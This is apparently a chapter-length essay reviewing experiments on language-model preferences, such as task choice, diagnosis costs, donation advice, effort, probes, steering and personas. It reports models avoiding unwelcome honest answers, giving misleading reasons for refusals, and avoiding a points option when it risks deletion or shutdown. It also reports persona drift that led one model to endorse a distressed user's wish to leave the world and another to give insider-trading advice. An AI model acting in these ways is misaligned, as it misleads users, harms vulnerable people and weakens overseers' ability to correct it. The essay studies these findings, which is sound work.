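In the first experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. The three tedious kinds of job were converting temperatures to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. The three creative kinds were writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke meanings for acronyms. For most jobs, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its answer and then did the version it had picked.

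For the second experiment, the researchers took 180 questions that people had posted on Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They also made 20 "leisure" questions by asking models to write about anything they liked and then having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that might have prompted each piece. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about why scientists were only now discovering so much about them. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories and answered the one it preferred in each pair.

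For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that OpenAI compiled from 44 occupations. Each model made 720 choices between tasks from different sectors of the economy and began each task it chose. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but they didn't tell the models about this limit before they chose.

### Scores for tasks

The researchers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one number and makes the chance of choosing an option depend on the difference between two numbers. They report the scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If options i and j have scores E_i and E_j, then

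P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_i − E_j)/400)).

For most models, the highest and lowest categories of question were more than 600 points apart. A difference of 600 makes the exponent −1.5, so the language model is predicted to choose the higher category about 97% of the time, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. Unlike the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, this scoring model has no separate number for how much each option's utility varies.

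The order of the options can sway a model, as it did when GPT-4o chose between money and a car, so Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias and removed it from the scores. Suppose a model has a bias of 200 points towards the first option, and one question scores 100 points more than another. The model picks the higher-scoring question about 85% of the time when it comes first, because its total advantage is 300 points, but only 36% of the time when it comes second, because it is then 100 points behind. Some of the measured biases were much larger than 200 points. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally good tasks about 257 times as often as the second.

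### Tedium, leisure and unwelcome answers

Models usually chose the short version of a tedious job more often than the short version of a creative job with the same output length. If they had just been avoiding long answers, the kind of job shouldn't have mattered. The difference tended to grow with capability, which Wang and colleagues measured with a composite index of benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though a correlation of 0.58 could easily arise by chance in so few models.

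The models may have been avoiding likely errors rather than tedium. All three tedious jobs have answers that someone can mark wrong, whereas nobody can show that a metaphor is incorrect. A model that had learned to avoid likely errors would also prefer sorting 80 words to sorting 160, and might have no preference about how many metaphors to write. Jobs that are dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same short word over and over, could help separate the two explanations.

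Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements came near the bottom. The models ranked the categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less about work tasks (median 0.53), though they generally ranked professional, scientific and technical work highest and real estate lowest.

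The leisure result may also reflect the wording of the questions, since a model wrote all 20 leisure questions and people wrote the other 180. The researchers did tell the question-writing model to imitate the casual style of Quora, and gave it real examples. Even if the subject matter explains the result, the models may have chosen these questions because they ask for the kind of text that models readily produce, rather than because of any attitude to leisure. What models do when left alone also depends on the setting. When they were asked to write freely, an annotating model described 336 of their 400 essays as contemplative. When they had free time and a computer terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

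A further analysis of 514 questions estimated the effect of one feature at a time. Each model rated every question on 15 features, including how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. A high rating on that feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, which means the question should beat an otherwise identical one with a low rating about 14% of the time. Obscenity lowered the score more, by 463 points, and a high risk of harm lowered it less, by 120. The models often disagreed about which questions deserved which ratings, but the aversion to giving unwelcome honest answers also appeared when the researchers used the majority's ratings.

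Wang and colleagues call this aversion "covert sycophancy", because a model that no longer flatters people may still avoid telling them what they don't want to hear. The forced choices fit that description, but they can't show how the model would behave if someone asked it only the unwelcome question. It might answer honestly every time, as a doctor who would rather give good news still reports a bad test result.

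### Fewer cycles, and the effect of position

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67. Position bias accounts for some of this. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so if a model always picked the first one, its choices would be effectively random and produce many cycles. When the researchers left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The correlation based only on the models' ranks weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, a value that chance could easily produce with 14 models. On the work tasks, leaving out seven strongly biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is weak evidence of any link.

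Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That is true for someone who wants to exploit a model's cycles. But the cause matters if we want to know whether capable models have better-ordered preferences about tasks, because a model may become more consistent just by reading the second option as carefully as the first. There is better evidence that preferences become stronger with capability, since the researchers removed position bias before measuring strength. They defined strength as the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from 50%. Its correlation with capability was 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the work tasks.

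### Preferences nobody meant to train

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't readily explain them. AI companies want to sell models that will do tedious work, and often reward models for doing it. They have no obvious reason to want a model that would rather discuss fungi than fix someone's computer, or one that dislikes real estate.

This is good evidence that nobody intended the preferences. It is weaker evidence about what caused them, because training often produces habits that aren't part of its objective, such as the coffee robot's steering by blue carpet. Similarly, a reward for correct answers could make a model avoid jobs it tends to get wrong, even if the company wanted it to do those jobs.

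The preferences also conflict less with helpfulness than they first seem to. Training rewards a model for doing the task it is given, and seldom involves a choice between two tasks. When a prompt leaves the choice to the model, a model that chooses to sort 80 words is still following instructions.

To find the source of the aversion to tedious jobs, researchers would have to compare models at different stages of training. A company first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to turn it into an assistant. If a base model already avoided tedious jobs, the likely source would be human writing, which contains many complaints about dull work. If the aversion appeared only in the assistant, the later training would be a more likely source. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so they say they can't tell which preferences come from which stage. The similarity between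 models from different companies suggests a common source, which could be overlapping training text or similar methods of training assistants.

### The costs behind a diagnosis

In all three experiments, the model knew what it was choosing. Doctors often have to choose without knowing which outcome will follow. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from decisions of this kind, using cases of structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model could say that the patient had a particular condition, say that the patient didn't, or defer the decision. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both extensive reasoning and very little.

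A model's decisions alone wouldn't reveal what it values. A model that readily diagnoses heart disease may treat a missed case as very bad, or it may overestimate how common the disease is. Economists face the same problem with Romeo. To address it, the researchers separately asked the model to estimate the probability that the patient was ill. They then looked for the penalties for errors that best explained the model's decisions, given those estimates.

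Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the model puts the probability of illness at 0.3, the expected costs are

diagnose illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7,
diagnose no illness: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2,
defer: 0.5.

The model should defer. With these costs, it should diagnose illness when the probability of illness is above 0.5, diagnose no illness when it is below 0.125, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs from many such decisions. They allowed for randomness by assuming that the probability of each action is proportional to e^(−expected cost). The model would then defer 43% of the time when the probability of illness is 0.3. If every cost were ten times as large, it would defer 88% of the time. Larger costs have the same effect on choices as less randomness, so only the ratios between costs are meaningful, such as the 4 to 1 between a missed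 illness and a false alarm.

The researchers then calculated how often each decision was the best one given the model's own estimates and the fitted costs. The decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent. When asked what costs they would use, all the models struggled to describe the ones that fitted their decisions, and the fitted costs matched those decisions substantially better than the stated costs did. All the models also had trouble adopting a new set of costs when a prompt specified one.

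The prompt's costs are a specified objective and the fitted costs are a derived one, so their mismatch shows that a model can understand an instruction about what matters without following it when it decides. The mismatch doesn't show that the fitted costs are inside the model. Those costs depend on the probability estimates, which the model gave in response to a different prompt and may not have used when it decided. The results didn't change significantly when Yamin and colleagues asked for the estimates in other ways or added noise to them. They also used the fitted costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if its costs or beliefs changed, and found these predictions useful even for models that were not fully consistent.

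### Advice follows preference, but effort may not

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences and then looked for their effects on behavior. They asked five unnamed models to compare 72 entities that people might donate to, covering all 2,556 pairs five times each. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly. These rankings agreed closely with those from the comparisons (correlations of at least 0.91).

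In new conversations, the models then advised a user on which of two entities to support. Their advice closely matched their own preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When they divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. All five models also refused to give donation advice more often when the choice involved entities they ranked lower. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. They described the choice as a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals for the quarter of entities they ranked highest, against 51–61% for the quarter they ranked lowest. A user who saw only one such answer could not tell that the model's ranking had affected it.

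It isn't surprising that advice follows preference so closely, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. A model that associates one charity with better words than another could answer both without wanting anything for either charity. The researchers therefore also used a less similar task, reading comprehension, to test whether a model would be more accurate when a correct answer would help an entity it liked. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset and said that the user would donate any prize money to a particular entity.

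Two of the five models did slightly better for entities they preferred. The accuracy of one rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. A third model tended to do worse for entities it preferred, though on the larger of two sets of questions the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The other two showed no significant relationship. On harder tasks that required using tools or breaking into computer systems, none of the five did significantly better for its favourite entities. The researchers caution that these tests compared only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

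Zhou and Ackerman tested effort more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They asked seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that its work would be entered in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Some outcomes were policies. Others were a number of lives saved, either of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species. They had already fitted a utility function to each model's choices among these outcomes, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

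A utility maximiser might write better for an outcome it ranks higher. Suppose careful writing raises the chance of winning a prize from 50% to 70% but lowers the writer's utility by 1 unit. If the prize is worth 10 units, care adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected utility, so it is worthwhile. If the prize is worth 2 units, care adds only 0.4 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost. If care doesn't lower her utility, the writer should write as well as she can for both prizes.

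Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for one in the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways, to test whether anything could change the quality of the writing.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
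|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of a model and a task showed a reliable gain from offering the preferred outcome, whereas 25 showed one when the model was urged to do its best. Urging effort also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while offering the preferred outcome added only about two words. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

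These comparisons show that the models weren't already doing their best for every prize, since they wrote better when asked to. But the results don't rule out a very small effect, such as the one Slama and colleagues found in two models, because the margin of error around 51.2% extends to 53.6%. A model may also have had no reason to believe that an essay could save a thousand lives. A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires*, a forum post about the study, raises a similar worry that an essay task with human lives at stake is hard to make realistic. The reply was that models would infer from a more explicit prompt what the experimenter wanted, and act on it.

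Models did write worse when the outcome was harmful, which complicates the conclusion that consequences don't motivate them. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that companies had probably trained models to avoid, and left out the cases in which a model refused. A learned reaction to anything harmful could therefore explain the drop, without the model weighing outcomes. There is also some evidence that good causes can affect effort. *Value Leakage* reports that how long models persist with one task depends on who will receive a donation at the end.

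### Points or deletion

An outcome may influence a model's choice more when it concerns the model itself. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points, but warned that picking 3 would bring a penalty. Depending on the version, the penalty was shutdown, deletion, more human oversight, restricted capabilities or less computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 3 had no penalty, and picking 2 earned free time instead. The researchers asked each model 50 times at every intensity.

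A curve fitted to each model's choices gives the intensity at which the model picked 3 half the time. When the penalty was deletion, this switching point was 4.14 for GPT-5, 4.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.1. On GPT-5's curve, the probability of picking 3 falls from about 82% at intensity 0 to about 10% at intensity 10. Opus 4.1 therefore took the points only when there was no risk of deletion, but it showed no significant response to any of the other penalties or to free time.

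Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward. The researchers found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of the 48, or about 10%, and no trade-off in 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to change its choices gradually, in response to restrictions on its capabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

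The test for coherence was strict, however. If a model had generally been picking 3 less often as the intensity rose, and then picked it more often at one intensity than at the one below, the combination couldn't count as coherent. GPT-5's response to deletion therefore counted as weak, although the share of 3s varied by 88 percentage points. A model that followed GPT-5's fitted curve exactly would usually fail too, because with only 50 trials at each intensity, chance would probably reverse at least one of ten small steps.

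The absence of a trade-off is also hard to interpret. A model that always picked 3 was pursuing the objective specified in the prompt. It may have had no preference about deletion, put the instruction first, or not believed the threat. Mikaelson and colleagues also considered whether a model might avoid deletion only to earn points in later rounds. They told the models that this was the final round, which should have removed that motive, but the models' choices didn't fit a purely strategic explanation.

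### Whether a chosen task is a stake

Economists pay the people in their experiments partly because people don't always do what they say they would. Someone may say she would give half of $20 to a stranger, then keep all of it when she has real money to divide. With real money, misreporting what she wants would cost her some of it. Wang and colleagues argue that their design follows the same logic, except that the consequence of a model's choice is having to do the chosen task.

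One advantage of this design is that the model has good reason to believe the prompt, because a model that picks the longer list really does have to sort it. Wang and colleagues add that a model that realises it is in a test must still sort the list it picks. The design therefore largely avoids the difficulty about belief that affects the studies of effort and deletion, where no sponsor will actually fund an outcome because a model wrote a good essay, and nobody will delete a model for picking 3.

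But a consequence is a stake only if it matters to the chooser. Money matters to almost everyone because it can buy so many things, so an economist can assume that a subject wants more of it without knowing her other preferences. We can't make a comparable assumption about a language model. If we count having to sort 160 words as a stake because the model prefers not to do it, we have assumed the preference that the stake was supposed to help us measure.

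A long task also takes time that a person could spend on something else, and it may bore her. In these experiments, a model that sorted 80 words instead of 160 could not use the time it saved, because the trial ended when it finished. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the length of the output, and acknowledge that this may not capture whatever effort is for a model.

On a dispositional reading, researchers don't need to show that the stake matters in this way, only that the model tends to choose some tasks over others when its choice determines what it does next. A further experiment could test whether the consequence makes any difference. Researchers could give the same models the same pairs of tasks, but tell them in half the trials that they won't have to do either. If the answers were the same, then making models do the work would have added nothing to just asking. If models avoided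 the long list only when they had to sort it, then they would be averse to sorting it, at least in the behavioural sense. Researchers could also measure how strong this aversion is by finding out how many extra metaphors a model would write to avoid sorting 80 words.

### What an ordering leaves out

A defender of the ordering-based account can now point to preferences that shape what a model does as well as what it says. Models choose between tasks fairly consistently and then do what they chose. Their rankings of charities carry over to the advice they give in separate conversations, and some models change their choice only when the penalty for it is severe enough. On Guala's view, this sensitivity to penalties separates a preference from a habit.

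The account has more trouble explaining effort. If a model prefers one outcome to another, and better writing would make that outcome more likely, an ordering over outcomes predicts that the model will write better for it. Zhou and Ackerman found no such improvement. A defender of the account can reply that the options were not really outcomes. Perhaps the model prefers naming one outcome to naming the other, and has no preference about how well it writes for either. An ordering can represent this without contradiction, but the preference then concerns little more than answers to questions about preferences. The defender would also need another ordering for the harmful outcomes and another for the urging to do better.

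The mismatch in Yamin and colleagues' study is easier to describe, because the account doesn't require a chooser to know its own ranking. People misdescribe their preferences too. But the account can't explain why a model's stated costs differ from the costs that fit its decisions, because it doesn't cover what produces the statements or the decisions.

The goal-based account doesn't automatically explain the results any better. If a single internal standard guided everything the models tested by Zhou and Ackerman did, it should have affected their essays as well as their choices. The results are compatible with several narrower influences on behaviour, or with training in helpfulness that outweighs whatever preferences a model has. Slama and colleagues consider a version of the second explanation, along with the possibility that the preferences are only shallow associations from training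 data. One could test these explanations by comparing models with more and less training in helpfulness. If models with less of this training did better work for the causes they preferred than for other causes, the preferences would have been there all along without showing in the effort of models with more of it.

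## Whether a language model's preferences belong to its character

Choices alone can't show whether anything inside a language model ranks the tasks it picks between. When developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), researchers can look for a ranking by recording and altering what the network computes while it chooses. But a network that would rather not write a threatening letter may prefer to write one after a prompt tells it to play a villain. If something inside the network ranks the two tasks, the ranking may belong to the network or to the character it is playing.

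### Reading a score and pushing on it

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a single score by multiplying each activation by its own weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. Suppose a layer produced only three activations, (2, −1, 3), and the probe had weights of (0.5, 1, 0.2) and a constant of 0. The score would be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. To make a probe for preferences, researchers fit utilities to a model's choices, record its activations for each option, and find the probe weights that best reproduce the utilities. They then test the probe on choices or options they left out.

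Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on their 500 outcomes to predict each outcome's average utility, and how much that utility varied, from the model's activations for that outcome alone. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest they predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. The largest models' activations for an outcome therefore contain enough information to place it in the ranking before the model compares it with anything.

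But a model may not use everything that a probe can read from it, as with the map that Arghal and colleagues read from a maze-solving model. Similarly, a speedometer shows a car's speed, but moving the needle won't make the car go faster. A probe might also predict utility from some other feature. If a model nearly always prefers cures to diseases, a probe could do well by detecting which of the two a sentence describes, even if nothing in the model assigned a value to either.

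In steering, researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations and let the network continue its computation. Adding 0.4 times the weights to the three activations gives (2.2, −0.6, 3.08), and the probe's score rises from 0.6 to about 1.12. This rise follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence about the model. We learn something about the model only if it then chooses differently, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report testing their probes this way.

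### A direction that moves one model's choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried both reading and steering. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Their probe read the activations at or near the end of the user's message. On new tasks, its scores correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. When they trained it on all but one topic and tested it on the one left out, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. It also did better than a probe trained on the output of a separate program that only encodes what a text is about.

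Other tests kept the task the same and changed what came before it, which would not affect a state that recorded only the task's content. When a prompt included "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese shifted along with the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task on that subject showed the largest difference in score among 50 tasks.

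Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and it chose that same task about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random direction had no effect. They chose the setting after seeing the results, so it is more certain that the effect is large than that the percentages are exact.

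The same method shifted Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better at the layer tested than it predicted Gemma's at the layer where steering worked. Steering up to 40 times harder had no clear effect. The trial was small, with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken this kind of steering. Even so, the probe's accuracy didn't indicate whether steering would work.

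Gemma may not depend on the direction either. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98–99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, in one case a quarter of them. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the choice is spread over many directions, so the model can still make it without this one. A less favourable explanation is that the direction can override the process Gemma normally uses to choose but isn't part of that process.

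It is also unclear what the direction represents. Gilg and colleagues call it evaluative, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. But the probe also separates true statements from false ones, and on Gemma the order reverses when a prompt tells the model to play a compulsive liar. So the direction might instead represent what the current character would probably say or do. Boosting a task would then make it look more in character, and the model would pick it. On either interpretation, Gemma, unlike the tray machine, contains a state that grades options and can change its choices. But grading tasks by how well they suit a character isn't obviously the same as grading them as better or worse.

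### Seven characters in one network

Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default Assistant with six prompted characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and a sadist called Damien Kross. Damien's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). But when the researchers applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while Gemma played Damien, the probe's scores correlated positively with Damien's utilities (0.24). If the probe detected only what the Assistant would want, its scores should have fitted Damien's choices as badly as the Assistant's utilities did. In all 42 combinations of one character's probe and another's choices, the probe did better than the similarity between the two characters would predict.

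The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery for preferences, though a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Damien's utilities. The probes also remained biased toward the characters they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six prompted characters and applied it to another, its scores correlated on average at 0.67 with the first character's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's.

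Steering along the Assistant's direction produced a stronger result, moving the prompted characters' choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could even make Damien choose helpful tasks, which suggests that the direction does more than make the model obey its persona prompt. In open conversation, the same steering made Damien more evil but left the Assistant at the bottom of the scale for evil.

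Shared machinery in Gemma doesn't settle who has the preferences. Two tenants might share a thermostat, which one sets to 17 degrees by day and the other sets to 21 in the evening. An engineer could use the dial to read and change either tenant's setting, but she wouldn't conclude that the tenants are one person or that the thermostat likes warm evenings.

Some writers picture every character as a mask worn by one hidden agent. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probes for different characters were all biased towards the Assistant's preferences, as they might be if the Assistant were that agent. After controlling for the character each probe was trained on and the one it was tested on, they found that the remaining pattern matched the mathematician's preferences slightly better than the Assistant's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant, but the test could have missed a hidden agent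 whose preferences didn't resemble those of any of the seven characters.

The results are mixed for characters that come from further training instead of a prompt. In all eleven such versions of Llama-3.1-8B tested, a probe trained on the ordinary model again beat the baseline. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own character. Training may have given the sadist a partly separate set of preferences, or characters may generally be more separate in larger models.

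### How long the Assistant stays in character

If the preferences belong to the Assistant, it matters how reliably a model remains the Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each role. They subtracted the average across roles from the average for the default Assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which measures how Assistant-like a model's current state is.

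Steering along this axis changed how fully the models took on a role. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Models also drifted without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

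The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where a model's reply fell on the axis. Familiar requests could therefore return a model to its Assistant persona. When a prompt told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, Qwen gave unethical advice at first. After answering several practical questions, it refused about half the time when the user asked about a fake passport.

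Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers models to the default persona. None of the three models was a frontier model, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The axis also measures how Assistant-like a model is, not what it prefers. But if preferences change with the character, a test that asks each question in a new conversation may be weak evidence of what the same model would choose after a long conversation about its own consciousness.

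The Assistant may also be less distinct from other characters than its name suggests. Lu and colleagues used the axis from trained assistants to steer base models, which made them more likely to sound like therapists or consultants when they described themselves. So the Assistant seems to inherit much of its character from helpful people in the training text.

### Network, conversation or persona

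Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. They consider three candidates the strongest: the virtual instance, which is roughly a single running conversation; the instance-persona, a character within one conversation; and the model-persona, a character that the same model can bring to many conversations. The trained network is another candidate. The number of bearers of preferences depends on which candidate one accepts.

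| Bearer of the preferences | Two separate chats with the Assistant | One chat in which the Assistant becomes Damien |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | One bearer | One bearer |
| Conversation | Two bearers | One bearer |
| Persona within a conversation | Two bearers | Two bearers |
| Persona across conversations | One bearer | Two bearers |

The network is the most obvious candidate for what has the preferences, because it contains what the model learned in training and outlasts every conversation. But it can play a slacker for one user while it plays a mathematician for another. We could say that it has conditional preferences, such as preferring easy tasks when it plays the slacker, just as a person might want coffee in the morning and wine in the evening. However, the network would then have a set of preferences for every character that a prompt can describe and it can play. Knowing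 them all would tell us very little about what it would choose until we knew which character it was playing.

Beckmann and Butlin base their case for the virtual instance on how attention works. When a network produces a new token, it can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens in the same conversation. These links resemble psychological connections such as memory and normally don't reach into other conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers also ties the bearer to a conversation. He thinks we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware, and that this entity has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

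A conversation could still be a single bearer of preferences even if different computers produce its successive replies, just as a bank account remains the same account when it moves to another server. But if the conversation is the bearer, its preferences can reverse because somebody typed a paragraph about Damien Kross. People's preferences rarely change so completely or for so little reason.

Attributing the preferences to the persona avoids this problem, because they change when the character does. Gilg and colleagues add that a being whose welfare matters seems to need broadly consistent preferences, which makes personas better candidates than models. But Lu and colleagues' results make it hard to say where a persona ends. Llama moved away from the Assistant gradually as the distressed user talked to it, and no reply stands out in the measurements as the point where one character stopped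 and another began.

The persona seems the most useful of these units for predicting choices, since the six prompts changed Gemma's preferences so much. Changing the preferences may still require work on the network. Steering changed the activations that several characters share, and Damien's choices moved along with the Assistant's.

### Preferences in a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us use words like "belief" and "desire" to explain what it does without forgetting how unlike a person it is. When an actor plays Hamlet, we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without saying that the actor does.

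They admit that the comparison with acting is imperfect, because a language model doesn't commit to one part in advance. It is more like an improviser, or a simulator that maintains many possible characters at once and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. Suppose the opening lines fit a patient tutor with probability 0.6 and an impatient one with probability 0.4. A patient tutor would sigh at the next question one time in ten, and an impatient one six times in ten. If the reply includes a sigh, the probability of the impatient tutor rises to 0.24/(0.06 + 0.24) = 0.8, and later replies will probably be impatient too.

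A model can therefore fail a test of coherence even if each character it plays has consistent preferences. Suppose that in each new conversation a model is equally likely to play any of three characters, who rank coffee, tea and cocoa as the three members of the hiring committee ranked their candidates. Over many conversations, the model's choices form the same cycle as the committee's votes. Training that makes one character much more likely than the others would remove the cycle without changing any character's ranking.

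A critic can object that the pure role-play view depends on a contrast between an actor's desires and his character's, which may not exist for a language model. An actor who plays Hamlet has other desires outside the theatre. If a network has no desires apart from those of its characters, it is less clear that those desires are only pretend. By Dennett's standard, a character has desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever produces that behaviour. Chalmers's view is also a rival to pure role-play, because he attributes the quasi-desires to the virtual entity itself.

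Another possible criticism is that the puzzle about roles arises only if we look for one set of desires in the whole network. If we assign desires to each conversation instead, Gemma's slacker and its mathematician no longer contradict each other. A defender can reply that this doesn't explain why the character can change within a single conversation.

The steering results show that playing a character can involve more than how a model describes itself. Steering along the same direction changed both Damien's choices and the Assistant's, although only Damien had a persona prompt. But this is as consistent with role-play as with desire, since an improviser also has to work out what her character would prefer.

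### An agent that wants to hold a party

A chatbot's desires are hard to locate because they depend on activations and prompts, but a language agent's are stored in a file that people can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the term "language agent" for a system that combines a language model with stored observations, goals and plans, and a program that selects what the model reads. Their main examples are the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which inhabit a simulated town called Smallville.

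Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program records its observations as sentences. The language model rates how important these memories are and draws general conclusions from them, including conclusions about the agent's own values. The model then writes a plan for the day, which the agent follows and can revise. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of Smallville, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

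Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has a desire on most leading theories. On a dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent invited people it believed lived in the town, which tended to bring about a party. An interpretationist asks whether desires make good sense of the agent's behaviour. Without a desire for the party, it would be hard to explain what all those conversations had in common.

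A representational theory of desire requires more. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom the paper cites, held that a desire must be a state that has content and causal powers, and that the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of it. The sentence about the party has content because it is in English. It affects what the agent does because the program passes it to the language model. We can also predict from it that an agent who wants a party and believes that parties need guests will probably invite some.

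On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't tie desire to conscious experience, and that someone could act from duty without taking any pleasure in it.

The party goal is a specified objective, because someone wrote it, but it is also inside the system and guides what it does. An engineer could probably redirect the agent by changing "party" to "funeral", but she couldn't redirect the CoinRun agent by changing one word.

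But the sentence doesn't mention invitations or guests. The language model has to supply those steps, and it may not do so. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play Damien, a sadist, then asked it what makes a meaningful life. It refused the role and talked about empathy and growth. When they asked again while steering along the preference direction, it praised betrayal and screams. The written desire was the same both times, so something in the network helped determine whether that desire affected the answer.

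### The novelist and her characters

The main objection is that the text only steers a simulated character. The language model takes a description of someone who wants to plan a party and predicts what such a person would do next. A novelist does much the same, and nobody thinks her characters really want anything.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a novelist who gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then reasons step by step about what each would do. They compare these characters to a marionette, which could behave in very complicated ways even though the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They suggest that a system has no beliefs or desires of its own if another being's thoughts about its behaviour explain that behaviour in this way. This excludes the novelist's characters, because she decides what they do by thinking about it.

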